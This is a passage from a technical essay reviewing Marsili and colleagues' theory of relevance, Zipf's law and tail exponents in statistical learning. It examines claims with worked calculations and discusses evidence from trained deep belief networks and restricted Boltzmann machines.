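| 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2.16 | 1.56 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 5, 2, 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

When all the observations differ, every state in the sample gets the same estimate of u, so the relevance is zero. It is also zero when all the observations agree, because the sample then covers only one state and there is no other to compare it with. The third row has the highest relevance possible with eight observations, 1.56 bits.

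Relevance is zero when all the outcomes in a sample are identical, which understates what the sample shows if the modeller knows what else could have happened. After a thousand identical outcomes, any particular other state very probably has a probability below 0.3%, which puts its u at least 5.8/β below that of the observed state. The sample has then identified s₀, the state with the highest known part, and prediction requires little else. Relevance doesn't reflect this because it compares only states that appear in the sample. Marsili and Roudi chose this restriction deliberately, since they want a measure that works even without a full list of the possible states.

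They also use relevance to limit how complicated a model the data can support. The number of parameters that one can estimate from M observations is, approximately, at most

2M · H[K] / log M

For 895 observations of votes by the nine US Supreme Court justices, the limit is 626 parameters. A model with interactions between pairs of justices needs only 45. Nine two-way votes have 512 possible outcomes, so 511 parameters are enough for any distribution over them, and the limit excludes none.

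The limit is much stricter for a family of 105,709 protein sequences, at 20,659 parameters. The models biologists use to predict which parts of a protein touch would need about 30 million. Such models can still be useful because they include knowledge that is not in the counts, such as the fact that contacts involve pairs of positions. Marsili and Roudi accept that prior knowledge can make a complex model identifiable even when the relevance is zero. Relevance therefore measures what can be learned from the data without assuming anything about how u varies, not even that similar states have similar values.

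### Why the most informative samples follow power laws

Samples with the same resolution can differ widely in relevance, and Marsili and colleagues look for the ones with the most. Let q_k = k·m_k/M be the share of observations that belong to states seen k times. The two entropies become

H[K] = −Σ q_k log q_k

H[s] = log M − Σ q_k log k

To maximise relevance at a given resolution, one maximises H[K] + μH[s], where the number μ sets the resolution, while keeping the sum of the shares at 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each q_k to zero gives

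log q_k = constant − μ log k

so q_k is proportional to k^(−μ), and the number of states seen k times is

m_k ∝ k^(−1−μ)

This is a power law with Zipf exponent μ. The exponent is also the number of bits of relevance gained for each bit of resolution given up. Describing the data more coarsely therefore gains more bits of relevance than it loses in resolution when μ is above 1, and fewer when μ is below 1.

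The sum of the two entropies is largest at μ = 1, which gives Zipf's law. The number of states seen at least k times is then proportional to 1/k, so the second most common state appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. States seen 10 to 20 times account for about as many observations as states seen 100 to 200 times. Since log K(s) estimates βu(s), such a sample spreads its observations evenly over a wide range of u.

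The derivation ignores that m_k must be a whole number, which Marsili and colleagues call "a very rough approximation". Marsili and Roudi report that a later analysis that treats m_k as random gives the same law.

The exponent μ also depends on sample size. The 2013 paper draws samples of between 1,721 and about 1.5 million households from US census data and counts how many live in each city. μ is above 1 in the small samples and falls as the sample grows. Once the sample contains about 0.5% of the individuals, its distribution of city sizes matches the actual one.

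None of this explains why a real sample should be maximally informative. Marsili and colleagues suggest that the choice of variables may be responsible. Variables for which β is far below 1 produce mostly noise, and those for which it is far above 1 hardly vary. A scientist who looks for variables between these extremes will tend to find Zipf's law.

For example, Marsili and Roudi infer that the city is more informative than the ZIP code about where people decide to live, because city populations follow a power law and ZIP code populations do not. But a postal service has its own reasons for making delivery areas similar in size. ZIP codes could therefore have similar populations because of how it drew the boundaries, even if residents care a lot about their neighbourhood.

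### Choosing variables by their relevance

Marsili and colleagues test the idea on the family of proteins that help cells respond to signals, using 62,074 sequences of 112 sites each. They rank the sites by how well evolution has conserved them, meaning how little the amino acid at a site varies across sequences. They then take the n most conserved sites as s and calculate both entropies for each n.

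With all 112 sites, most sequences appear only once and the relevance is low. With only two sites, a single combination accounts for most of the data. The relevance peaks at n = 22 sites, where the frequencies approximately follow Zipf's law. If conserved sites are the ones that matter for the protein's function, this peak gives a rough estimate of how many there are.

Their second procedure starts with no sites and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the relevance of the combination, without using conservation. This greedy search reaches a higher relevance with far fewer sites, peaking at three. The first two sites it picks are among the least conserved in the protein, while the next ten are among the most conserved. They take this as a hint that relevant variables should capture how the sequences vary as well as what the protein has to preserve.

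The number three may simply reflect the size of the database. Two sites have 441 possible combinations of amino acids, three have 9,261 and four have 194,481. With 62,074 sequences, the counts for highly variable sites are bound to become sparse at around the third or fourth site, and relevance then falls. A larger database would probably move the peak to a larger number of sites without any change in the biology. The paper also does not compare the sites it chooses with those that biologists know to be important for this protein's function.

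Marsili and Roudi provide better evidence that relevance detects real structure by comparing these data with a shuffled version, which keeps each site's mix of amino acids but removes the correlations between sites. For the most conserved sites, shuffling raises the noise, H[s] − H[K]. The relevance of the real sequences therefore depends partly on which amino acids occur together. However, shared ancestry could also produce such correlations, and shuffling removes those too.

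The 2013 paper applies the same measure to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, using counts of how often each word occurs in different segments of the text. Among words that occur at least 100 times, those with the highest relevance include "generation", "seed" and "bird", while "and" and "that" are near the bottom. In this example, readers can check that the ranking makes sense.

### Zipf's law without an objective

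Long before this work, people had found Zipf's law in many places and explained it in various ways. Mora and Bialek, in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010), connect it with the critical points of physics, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. If we define the energy of a state as minus the logarithm of its probability, Zipf's law means that the number of states grows exponentially with energy, exactly as fast as each state's probability falls. Physical systems do this only at special points. Evolution might therefore have tuned neurons or immune systems to such a point.

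Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013), in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning*, show that Zipf's law can arise without tuning. In their simplest model, neurons fire independently of each other, but a hidden variable that changes during the experiment makes all of them more or less likely to fire. If the hidden variable varies enough and there are many neurons, the firing patterns follow Zipf's law.

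An example with coins, which is not from the paper, helps show why. Suppose we toss 100 coins together, all with the same chance of heads, and draw that chance uniformly at random between 0 and 1 before each toss. Every number of heads from 0 to 100 is then equally likely. Only one pattern is all heads, while about 10^29 patterns have 50 heads, so all-heads is about 10^29 times as likely as any particular pattern with 50 heads. The probability of a pattern is inversely proportional to the number of patterns with the same number of heads. If we rank patterns from most to least likely, and give equally likely patterns the last rank in their group, rank times probability only rises from 0.02 to 0.12 over the whole range.

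Schwab and colleagues find the same in simulations of 200 units that differ from each other. On a logarithmic plot of probability against rank, the slope is −1.012, close to the −1 of Zipf's law, and it is −1.011 when the units also interact randomly. They also divide the activity of a motion-sensitive blowfly neuron into patterns of 40 one-millisecond intervals. These patterns nearly follow Zipf's law, and so do those of a simulated neuron that only responds to the same moving stimulus and pauses briefly after each spike.

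Words behave similarly. Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf’s Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, split a collection of words by part of speech. There are few conjunctions, all common, and many nouns, most of them rare. Except for verbs, the individual parts of speech do not obey Zipf's law, but the mixture does. Differences between the parts of speech explain 58% of the variance in log frequency. They stress that such mixing is only one of many possible mechanisms for Zipf's law. In an earlier version, *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (2014), they describe growth processes as a widely accepted explanation for city sizes. In such models, cities grow and shrink by random amounts, and the models do not include people weighing up the advantages of living in them.

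A later paper, *Extrinsic vs Intrinsic Criticality in Systems with Many Components* (2023), favours hidden variables over critical points as the explanation for Zipf's law, at least for simple models in which every unit interacts with all the others. It finds that such models fluctuate too little at their critical point to produce Zipf's law in samples of realistic size.

Hidden variables can make log K(s) a bad estimate of u, which is a serious difficulty for the inverse problem. Applied to the coins, the formula makes u 67/β higher for all-heads than for a pattern with 50 heads, although coins don't maximise anything. The theory allows unknown variables to change between observations, but it assumes that they affect each state independently. The coins violate this assumption because the chance of heads affects all the patterns at once, much as a commuter's dislike of waiting affects both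 the red and the blue bus.

Marsili and Roudi reply that Zipf's law cannot depend on any specific mechanism, because it is found in both the words of a language and the immune system of zebrafish. They see it as a "certificate of significance", a sign that the chosen variables are informative about whatever generated the data. They leave the question of how the variables are informative to further study.

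This is a reasonable defence of relevance as a way to detect structure, since the patterns of coins do reveal that the chance of heads varies. But someone who hits the keys of a typewriter at random, including the space bar, also produces "words" that roughly follow Zipf's law, because there are a few short words that are each common and many long ones that are each rare. These words are informative about the typing but express no concept. Zipf's law is therefore little evidence that a system has an objective, and the modeller can read u from the counts only if it has one.

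Experiments can distinguish some of the explanations. Schwab and colleagues suggest changing how much a suspected hidden variable fluctuates, for instance by showing an animal a less varied stimulus. If that variable is responsible for Zipf's law, the law should disappear once the variation is small enough. Aitchison and colleagues instead hold the variable fixed within existing data and check whether the range of frequencies narrows, as it does for most parts of speech.

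### When resolution works better

Relevance has also done worse than resolution in a direct comparison. A clustering algorithm sorts items into groups of similar ones, so the group is the state s and its size is K(s). Different algorithms produce different groups, and a useful criterion would help choose between them without knowing the correct grouping. Sikdar, Mukherjee and Marsili (2020), in *Unsupervised ranking of clustering algorithms by INFOMAX*, tested this on many datasets for which a correct grouping was available. For a given number of groups, the algorithm with the highest resolution usually produced the grouping closest to the correct one.

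Marsili and Roudi answer that these comparisons used few groups with many members each. Nearly every group then has a different size, so relevance is almost equal to resolution and adds nothing. They repeat the comparison with ten algorithms and the daily returns of 4,000 New York stocks. When the algorithms sort the stocks into many small groups, the sum of resolution and relevance predicts the best algorithm better than resolution alone. This supports their answer, but it is only one dataset, and the best predictor was the sum rather than relevance alone.

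Relevance can also be higher for a wrong grouping than for the correct one, as it is for a well-known set of measurements of 150 iris flowers. Marsili and Roudi use this dataset to illustrate how relevance can favour the better of two algorithms. The flowers belong to three species with 50 specimens each, so the correct grouping has a resolution of 1.58 bits. Its relevance is zero, because all three groups have the same size. If an algorithm puts a single flower in the wrong group, the sizes become 49, 50 and 51, and the relevance rises to 1.58 bits.

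The jump occurs because relevance treats any two different counts as distinguishable. With 150 random draws from three equally common species, each count would typically vary by about 6, so counts of 49 and 51 are not evidence that u differs. In well-sampled data, relevance can therefore greatly overstate how many levels of u one can tell apart.

### Are heavy tails unlearnable?

Marsili makes a stronger claim in his 2019 paper, that no series of experiments can reveal u if the tail exponent γ is below 1. His argument concerns how one should revise a theory after a surprising measurement. Let p₀(s) be the current theory, and suppose that an experiment finds an average for some quantity q(s) which differs from the predicted one. The standard recipe is to adopt the distribution that has the measured average and otherwise departs from p₀ as little as possible:

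p_new(s) = p₀(s) exp(g·q(s)) / Z(g)

The number g is chosen so that the distribution's average matches the measured average, and the normaliser Z(g) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each further measurement adds a term to the exponent, and the sum of these terms gradually becomes an estimate of βu(s).

The normaliser is the average of exp(g·q) under the old theory. If the chance that q exceeds x falls as exp(−x^γ) with γ below 1, this average is infinite for any positive g. For example, with γ = 1/2 and g = 0.01, the product of exp(g·x) and exp(−x^γ) is exp(0.01x − √x). This product shrinks until x reaches 2,500, returns to 1 at x = 10,000, and then grows without limit. The recipe therefore gives no new theory, and Marsili concludes that such systems are unlearnable.

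But the known variables have only 2^n configurations in the model. With n = 20, γ = 1/2 and a scale of 1, the largest value of q is about 192, and the normaliser is a sum of about a million finite terms. The recipe therefore works for any average between the smallest and largest values of q.

The result is strange, though, because the revised theory matches the measured average while giving little probability to values near it. If all configurations start out equally likely, the expected average is 2. Suppose the experiment then measures 50. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, the revised theory puts about a fifth of the probability on the six highest configurations, all with q above 140, and most of the rest on ordinary ones with q below 10. Only about 4% goes to configurations with q between 30 and 70. The claim therefore has some merit as a warning about this recipe, but an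 infinite normaliser is not the obstacle in a finite system.

Marsili notes in a footnote that other recipes exist. One is to mix the old theory with a new one, keeping the old with probability 1 − ε and replacing it entirely with probability ε. He sees little learning in this, because one either ignores the observation or discards everything one knew. The strange answer above is nearly such a mixture.

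He also suggests measuring a power of q. If γ = 1/2, the square root of q has an exponential tail, and the normaliser is finite for small enough g even in an infinite system. An experimenter who records individual values of q can average their square roots rather than the values themselves. Whether the system is learnable therefore depends on which quantity the experimenter averages.

Estimating u from the outcome counts, using log K(s), avoids the recipe because it needs no normaliser. This works at any γ for which the Gibbs formula holds, but the number of observations needed depends on γ, the tail exponent. For the same two states, whose known parts differ by 0.2, with 100 unknown variables, the better state's lead reaches twice its standard error after about 400 observations at γ = 1 and about 8 million at γ = 1/2. With 1,000 unknown variables and γ = 1/2, it takes about 800 million.

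Thin tails create the opposite difficulty. At γ = 2 and with 1,000 unknown variables, the worse state appears only about once in 38,000 observations. A few observations show which state is better, but the modeller needs a great many to estimate how much better it is.

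## Why an efficient representation may not depend on the size of its environment

The number of unknown variables, m, changes how strongly the known part determines the outcome at every tail exponent except γ = 1. Marsili argues that γ = 1 describes systems with an efficient representation, an internal description that keeps as much information about the source of the data as its size allows. In a network that processes images, for example, s is the state of an internal layer and t is the state of the layers between s and the image.

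His 2019 argument has six steps:

1. In an efficient representation, inputs that lead to the same internal state s differ only by noise.
2. Among all representations of the same size, an efficient one keeps the most information about the source of its inputs.
3. The number of states must then fall exponentially as u rises, so the known part has tail exponent γ = 1.
4. The unknown part has the same kind of tail, with a scale of 1.
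5. With such a tail, the inverse temperature β is 1 for every m.
6. Adding unmodelled variables therefore leaves the probabilities of the outcomes unchanged.

### Where the exponential law comes from

*Statistical Criticality arises in Most Informative Representations* (Cubero, Jo and colleagues, 2018) derives the exponential law from a basic fact of information theory. When an input consists of many weakly dependent variables, nearly all the inputs that occur have about the same probability on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, nearly every series of 10,000 tosses has close to 7,000 heads, and all series with the same number of heads are equally likely.

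They assume that this holds for the inputs as a whole, and argue that it also holds for the inputs within one state, because those inputs differ only by noise. The probability of a state is then its share of the inputs, so a state that covers a thousand times as many images as another is a thousand times as probable.

Let E(s) = −log p(s). Information theorists call this the coding cost of s, because it is the length of the label that an efficient code would give to s. If W(E) states have cost E, each of them has probability exp(−E), and their total probability is

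q(E) = W(E) exp(−E)

Wherever q(E) is not exponentially small, W(E) must grow roughly as exp(E), which is the exponential law.

This last step holds for any probability distribution, so it is less informative than it seems. Marsili and Roudi acknowledge that ordinary physical systems also satisfy the law, but only over a narrow range of E. An efficient representation has to satisfy it over a wide range, and the argument about noise does not explain why the range should be wide.

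The width comes from the requirement to keep as much information as possible. The measure of information is again the relevance, now defined as the entropy of the cost E instead of the entropy of the counts in a sample:

H[E] = −Σ q(E) log q(E)

H[s] = Σ q(E) E

The resolution H[s] is the size of the representation. The highest relevance at a given size follows in the same way as for samples. Maximising H[E] + (μ − 1)H[s] gives

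log q(E) = constant + (μ − 1)E, and hence W(E) ∝ exp(μE)

For a network, u(s) is log p(s), so E falls by 1 whenever u rises by 1. The number of states at level u therefore falls as exp(−μu), where μ is the Zipf exponent that a sample of the states would have. The tail exponent is 1, and the relative strength is Δ = 1/μ. At μ = 1, every level of u is equally probable.

Marsili and Roudi illustrate the result with a machine whose states belong to classes of fixed sizes. Suppose there are 20 classes, with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 524,288 states. At μ = 1 each class has probability 1/20, so the single state in the smallest class is as likely as all the states in the largest class combined. Identifying a state takes 13.8 bits on average, of which 4.3 bits identify the class and 9.5 bits are noise. A machine with about 14,500 equally likely states would also need 13.8 bits, but its relevance would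 be zero.

A very informative representation can have a relevance of zero, as the correct grouping of the iris flowers does. A network with one internal state for each of ten equally common handwritten digits is another example.

Marsili and Roudi defend the measure with an argument by Duranthon, Marsili and Xie. States that represent the same features of the data should have the same probability, so E depends only on the features. The states must then carry at least H[E] bits about the features. The bound holds for the digits, where the relevance is 0 and the states carry 3.3 bits. But the argument only makes relevance a lower bound on this information, and the representation with the highest lower bound need not be the most informative.

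The exponential law thus follows from defining efficiency by relevance. Duranthon, Marsili and Xie adopt this definition in *Maximal Relevance and Optimal Learning Machines* (2019) and conjecture that it applies to real learning machines.

### What happens as the environment grows

At γ = 1, an extra unknown variable raises the typical best value of v by about 0.69 at every s and leaves the size of the noise unchanged, so it does not affect any comparison between states.

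This holds exactly only in the limit of many unknown variables, but it is nearly true with just a few. For two states whose known parts differ by 0.2, the better one wins with probability 0.566 if there is one unknown variable, 0.553 if there are three, and 0.550 if there are many. This calculation is not in the papers.

Marsili's example is a network that sorts images into classes. Once the images are sharp enough, the classes should not depend on the number of pixels. Doubling the number of pixels along each side quadruples the total. Suppose the number of unknown variables also quadruples, from 100 to 400, while the number of known variables stays at 100.

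At γ = 1, the probabilities of the internal states do not change. At γ = 2 and Δ = 1/2, the internal state freezes, so the network would put nearly all the sharper images into a few states. At γ = 1/2 and Δ = 4, the coarse images instead occupy a few states, while the sharper ones spread over nearly all available states, almost regardless of u.

Marsili and Roudi also use this example, but they limit the conclusion to their "simplified picture", in which the number of unknown variables grows with the number of pixels. In real images, neighbouring pixels are similar, so a sharper image adds far fewer independent values of v than it adds pixels.

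The argument also needs the unknown part to have an exponential tail. Marsili assumes this, since the derivation from relevance concerns only u. A remark by Marsili and Roudi could help to justify the assumption. The best of many draws has a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is exponential even if the draws themselves have a thinner or heavier tail. If each value v(t|s) is already the best over some further variables, as in a network with many layers, v should therefore have an exponential tail.

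This works only for small additions, because the Gumbel approximation fails far out in the tail. Suppose each v(t|s) is the best over 100 further variables whose effects have γ = 2. The formula for β gives 16.7 for these variables alone. If the tail of v were exactly exponential, maximising over t as well would leave β at 16.7. But the system is choosing among the configurations of all the variables together, so β is 17.5 if t consists of 10 variables and 23.5 if it consists of 100.

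### Stronger and weaker additions

Marsili extends the result to more groups of unknown variables, but he gives all of them the same exponential distribution. If an added group's distribution has a larger scale, β changes. The following derivation is not in his paper.

Let the new variables z contribute a term y(z|t,s) with an exponential tail of scale Δ′. For fixed s and t, the best value of y is a constant plus Δ′η, where η is Gumbel noise. The chance that Δ′η exceeds a high level x falls as exp(−x/Δ′). To find the chance that v + Δ′η exceeds x, we average over v, which has density exp(−v):

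∫ exp(−v) exp(−(x − v)/Δ′) dv = [Δ′/(Δ′ − 1)] exp(−x/Δ′)

The integral converges if Δ′ is above 1, and the sum then has an exponential tail of scale Δ′. The system picks the best of 2^m such sums at each s, so the noise between states has size Δ′, and

β = 1/Δ′

A single new variable is enough for this if m is large, because the system can combine it with any of the 2^m configurations of the old variables. If Δ′ = 2, the known part counts for half as much as before. A representation with Δ = 3 then behaves like one with Δ = 1.5. One at the critical point, Δ = 1, behaves like one with Δ = 1/2, so its outcomes spread over nearly all the states. The invariance holds only if no unmodelled variable has a stronger effect than those already present, which nobody can check for variables that nobody has thought of.

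If the new variables are weaker, with Δ′ below 1, the tail of v dominates the sum and β stays at 1, however many of them there are.

Weak additions can be harmless at γ = 2 as well as in the exponential case. If there are as many new variables as old ones and the new term has a smaller scale than v, β stays the same. But the number of variables matters. Adding one variable to a hundred, with half the scale of v, lowers β from 16.7 to 15.0 at γ = 2 (this calculation is also not in the papers), but has no effect at γ = 1. Adding a new term doesn't raise β in either case. The earlier result that β grows with m at γ = 2 holds only if the new variables provide more draws of v without adding to its spread.

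### Retuning the scale

Marsili and Roudi give a second reason for wanting β = 1. A trained network assigns a probability p(s) to each internal state. When it receives real inputs, each state occurs with a frequency proportional to p(s)^β. These frequencies match the learned probabilities only if β = 1.

A network with a different tail exponent can also meet this condition, if training adjusts the scale of the unknown part to

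γ(m log 2)^(1−1/γ)

Except at γ = 1, this scale depends on m, so a network with the right scale for one environment has the wrong scale for a larger or smaller one. The table shows the effect on a network with the right scale for 100 unknown variables when only their number changes, rising to 400. The last column gives the new frequency of a state to which the network assigns a probability of 0.8, when there are only two possible states. The figures follow from Marsili and Roudi's formulas but do not appear in their review.

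| Tail exponent γ | Scale that gives β = 1 at m = 100 | Scale that gives β = 1 at m = 400 | β at m = 400 without retuning | New frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 0.0072 | 0.0018 | 1/4 | 0.59 |

Retraining can restore the match after every change of size. The advantage of γ = 1 is that a system does not have to detect or respond to the change. This could matter for an organism whose surroundings become more complicated, but it matters much less for a network that engineers retrain whenever they change the image format.

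Marsili and Roudi also say that γ = 1 is representative of systems with γ above 1 whose scales are at their critical values, since the number of states in those systems is approximately exponential in u over the range that actually occurs. However, this range grows only as the square root of the number of known variables n, whereas at γ = 1 it grows in proportion to n. For 10,000 known variables, a rough calculation that is not in the review gives a range of βu of about 120 at γ = 2 and about 6,900 at γ = 1.

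### The same frequencies, but different outcomes

The invariance concerns how often each outcome occurs across many environments, and it does not tell us whether the same outcome occurs in any two of them. Suppose a system with γ = 1 meets two independent environments, that is, two independent draws of the unknown part, while u stays the same. As mentioned earlier, Marsili finds that for Δ above 1 the two outcomes agree with average probability

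1 − 1/Δ

For a given u, the probability of agreement is the sum of p(s)² over all states. The chance that a weight exp(u(s)) exceeds w falls as a power law, w^(−1/Δ). Averaging the sum of squares over all landscapes with such weights gives 1 − 1/Δ. The gap between the highest and second-highest u is Δ on average, so a larger Δ makes it more likely that one state outweighs all the others.

Marsili's formula also covers larger numbers of environments. The probability that q + 1 of them all lead to the same outcome is

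(1 − 1/Δ)(1 − 1/(2Δ)) … (1 − 1/(qΔ))

He also calculates the average entropy of the outcome. Since the environment determines the outcome once u is fixed, this entropy is also the amount of information the outcome carries about the environment. The table lists these quantities, calculated from his formulas for a large system.

| Relative strength Δ | Two environments agree | Ten environments all agree | Information about the environment |
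|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | grows with n |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 3.7 bits |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 2 bits |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.7 bits |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.3 bits |

None of these numbers depends on m, so at Δ = 2 a system with a thousand unknown variables reacts to a new environment as much as a system with ten.

At the critical point Δ = 1, where the relevance is highest and the representation is best according to the theory, two environments almost never lead to the same outcome. In a finite system with n known variables, the probability that they do is roughly 1/(n log 2), or about 1.4% for n = 100 (this estimate is not in the paper).

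A system that is supposed to learn needs some of this sensitivity, because a representation that stayed in the same state whatever the environment did would carry no information about it. Marsili and Roudi contrast learning machines with physical systems in thermal equilibrium, such as a gas in a container, which retain no information about their surroundings except the temperature. They want the relation between a cell's internal state and its environment to be "neither constant nor too variable".

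But unchanged class frequencies are not enough in the image example. A network could classify 60% of a set of images as dogs and 40% as cats, and produce the same percentages for sharper versions of them, even if many images had switched classes. A user would want each picture of a dog to stay in the dog class.

The papers do not calculate how often this happens, but the model makes it possible. Suppose, as before, that the extra detail in the sharper image adds a new term y(z|t,s) and leaves u and v unchanged. If the new term has the same scale as v and there are many unknown variables, the best t for each state almost always changes. The outcome is then practically a fresh draw, which matches the old one with probability 1 − 1/Δ, or about half the time at Δ = 2. At the critical point, almost every image changes its state, although the frequencies of the states remain the same.

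If the new term has half the scale of v, the winning combination of s and t stays the same with probability about 0.63. The image also keeps its state when another combination with the same s wins, so the total probability that it keeps its state is 0.63 at the critical point and 0.81 at Δ = 2. Images keep their classes reliably only if the extra detail has a much weaker effect than the detail already available to the network. That may well be true of real images, but it doesn't follow from the exponential law. At γ = 2, with equally many old and new variables, a new term of half the scale also leaves the winning combination in place with probability 0.63.

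The argument therefore supports only statistical robustness to the number of unknown variables. Outcome frequencies stay the same when the environment gains more variables, provided that their effects are independent, exponential and no stronger than the existing ones. The argument gives no general reason to expect that a system will do the same thing when the unknown variables take new values, which is usually what people have in mind when they worry that a system will behave differently under unfamiliar conditions.

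The calculation does not cover small changes, such as a different value for one pixel, because any two environments in the model are completely unrelated. A real network would probably receive nearly the same v from two nearly identical images.

### What Marsili regards as speculative

Marsili calculates the phase diagram and the probability 1 − 1/Δ, but he introduces the discussion connecting them with learning, including the image example, as speculative. In the abstract, he says only that the result at γ = 1 is consistent with the expectation that efficient representations should not depend much on how detailed the description of the environment is. One argument leads from relevance to γ = 1, another leads from γ = 1 to a property that a good representation should have, and their agreement is mildly encouraging.

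At γ = 1, one can divide the known variables into two groups so that each group's contribution to u also has an exponential tail. Marsili finds it "tempting" to regard this self-similarity as a distinguishing feature of living systems. He notes that metabolite abundance and gene expression in cells reportedly follow Zipf's law, although that law has many other possible causes.

Marsili and Roudi speculate similarly about networks with many layers. In their model, information passes from one layer to the next without distortion only if β is 1 at every layer. They suggest this might be a general property of learning, in which "experts learn only from experts".

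Marsili conjectures that representations with Δ up to 1 depend mostly on the input data and hardly at all on the task, while those with Δ above 1 discard details the task does not require. If he is right, changing the output a network has to produce should alter its internal states gradually when Δ is below 1 and abruptly when Δ is above 1. This could be tested, but Marsili leaves the test to future work on specific architectures.

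## Evidence from trained neural networks

Between 2017 and 2021, Marsili and several collaborators compared the theory with small networks trained on images. The results broadly agree with the theory, but the tests are weak and give little evidence about how a trained network performs in a new environment. Two papers from 2026 address that question more directly, using different models.

### How an image selects the state of a layer

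In the deep belief networks of Xie and Marsili, s is the state of one layer and t is the state of the layer below it, nearer to the image. Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so s and the image x are connected only through t. For a given image, the most probable s is the one that maximises

log p(s) + max over t of v(t|s), with v(t|s) = log p(t|s) + B(t,x)

As before, p(s) is the learned probability of s. B(t,x) is the log probability of the image together with the best choice of states for the layers between the image and t. Because of B(t,x), v differs from one image to the next.

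Xie and Marsili point out that the balance can fail in two ways. If log p(t|s) outweighs B(t,x) at some layer, the layers above end up in the same state for every image. If v outweighs log p(s), nearly every image gets its own state, regardless of what the network has learned about which states are common.

They then treat the values of v as independent random draws with tail exponent γ and scale c. As in the general theory, the best value over t is a constant plus Gumbel noise, here of size c/c*. If q(s) is the fraction of images that lead to state s, and the layer below has m units, then

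q(s) = p(s)^β / Z, with β = c*/c and c* = γ(m log 2)^(1−1/γ)

q matches p only if β = 1, which requires v to have the scale c*. A Random Energy Model with the energies of v also freezes at this scale, so Xie and Marsili conclude that information about the data reaches the deep layers only if training tunes each layer close to a critical point. At γ = 2, the layer above 500 units in their main network needs a scale of 37, and the layer above 10 units needs 5.3 (both calculated from the formula for c*).

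If β is below 1, p is more concentrated than q, so images generated from p repeat the most common kinds and miss much of the variety in the data. If β is above 1, p is flatter than q, and the network generates too many images that would be rare in the data. Xie and Marsili recognise the first pattern in the deep layers of a network from *Resolution and Relevance Trade-offs in Deep Learning* (Song, Marsili and Jo, 2017), and the second in its shallow layers.

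The layered structure is another reason to doubt that the draws are independent, which was also the problem with the red and blue buses. The term log p(t|s) is the same for every image, so a new image changes only B(t,x), which does not depend on s. With 25 units above a layer of 30, B(t,x) has at most 2^30 values for each image, and each value affects all 2^25 states of the upper layer.

A match between q and p would also be weak evidence for the random-function model. As Xie and Marsili say themselves, a well-trained network reproduces the distribution of its data and assigns each image almost certainly to one state, which makes q close to p whether or not the model holds. The model's more distinctive prediction is that when q and p do not match, a network's states should lie on a straight line with slope β on a plot of log q against log p. Xie and Marsili's fits use the entropy of the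 states instead of measuring this slope.

### Digits, clothes and shuffled pixels

Song and colleagues trained deep networks and found that the layers had high relevance and that the frequencies of their states followed power laws. In the layer that best generated patterns like the training data, the frequencies followed Zipf's law.

Xie and Marsili's main network has ten hidden layers, which shrink from 500 units to 5. They trained it for 64 passes through MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They also trained the same architecture on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing. For comparison, they used untrained networks and networks trained on images with shuffled pixels. Shuffling keeps the overall brightness of each image but destroys its shapes.

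The entropy of each layer was calculated from its most probable state for each image. With 60,000 images, this entropy cannot exceed 15.9 bits, which it reaches when every image has its own state. In the untrained network, the entropy was close to this limit in the shallow layers and close to zero in the deep ones. After training on digits or clothing, the layers' entropies were spread fairly evenly between these extremes. Training on shuffled images gave a result similar to no training, so the gradual compression requires structured data.

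To compare the networks with the theory, Xie and Marsili matched each layer to the Random Energy Model with the same number of variables and the same entropy, and reported that model's relative strength Δ. In layers of 25, 20 and 15 units, Δ quickly approached a value near the critical point during training, whether they assumed γ = 1 or γ = 2. For untrained networks and those trained on shuffled images, the best-fitting Δ was away from the critical point.

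They repeated the fits with restricted Boltzmann machines, which have a single hidden layer connected to the pixels and no connections within a layer, and got similar results. Duranthon, Marsili and Xie had already trained such machines with 15 to 70 hidden units on images of digits reduced to 144 pixels. After training, the relevance was close to the maximum possible at the same resolution. In their review, Marsili and Roudi conclude that widely used architectures approach the ideal of an efficient representation "reasonably well", within the limits of the data.

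Physicists who study neurons test for criticality by raising the probabilities of a system's states to a power b, rescaling them to add up to 1, and looking for a peak in the variance of the energy −log p(s) as b changes. They treat a peak at b = 1 as a sign that the original system is critical. In a trained machine with 22 hidden units, Xie and Marsili found this peak at b = 2.23, while the relevance peaked close to b = 1. The variance is largest when the energies form two separate groups, one of which is a single dominant state, whereas relevance is largest when the energies cover a wide range densely. Xie and Marsili take this difference as a reason to prefer relevance, but the variance peak at 2.23 could equally mean that the machine is not critical in the usual sense.

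### How much the fits can distinguish

The fitted Δ of a wide layer is close to the critical value almost regardless of what the layer does, as Xie and Marsili acknowledge for layers of about 100 units or more. Their formula for large systems gives a layer of n units with an entropy of H bits a Δ of √(1 − H/n) times the critical value at γ = 2, so Δ approaches the critical value as n grows relative to H. The table, which is not from the paper, applies this formula to a layer that gives every image its own state and to one with half that entropy.

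| Units in the layer | Fitted Δ / critical Δ at 15.9 bits | Fitted Δ / critical Δ at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 120 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 60 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

A 500-unit layer that has compressed nothing is within 2% of the critical value. This closeness reflects the size of the dataset, because the number of images sets the limit of 15.9 bits. The fit distinguishes even less at γ = 1, where every entropy from about 10 bits to nearly n bits in a large layer gives a Δ between 1 and about 1.16.

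Most of the contrast between trained and untrained networks must therefore come from the narrow, deep layers, where the untrained network puts almost all images into one state and the trained network does not. This is a real effect of training, but many other theories of learning would also predict it.

It may also depend on the untrained network's initial weights. Xie and Marsili cite work by Schoenholz and colleagues on networks with random weights, where a signal reaches the deep layers only if the weights have roughly the right spread. In Xie and Marsili's own networks, the initial weights between the layers of 30 and 25 units have a standard deviation of about 1.3. With a different initial spread, the deep layers might respond to the image even before training.

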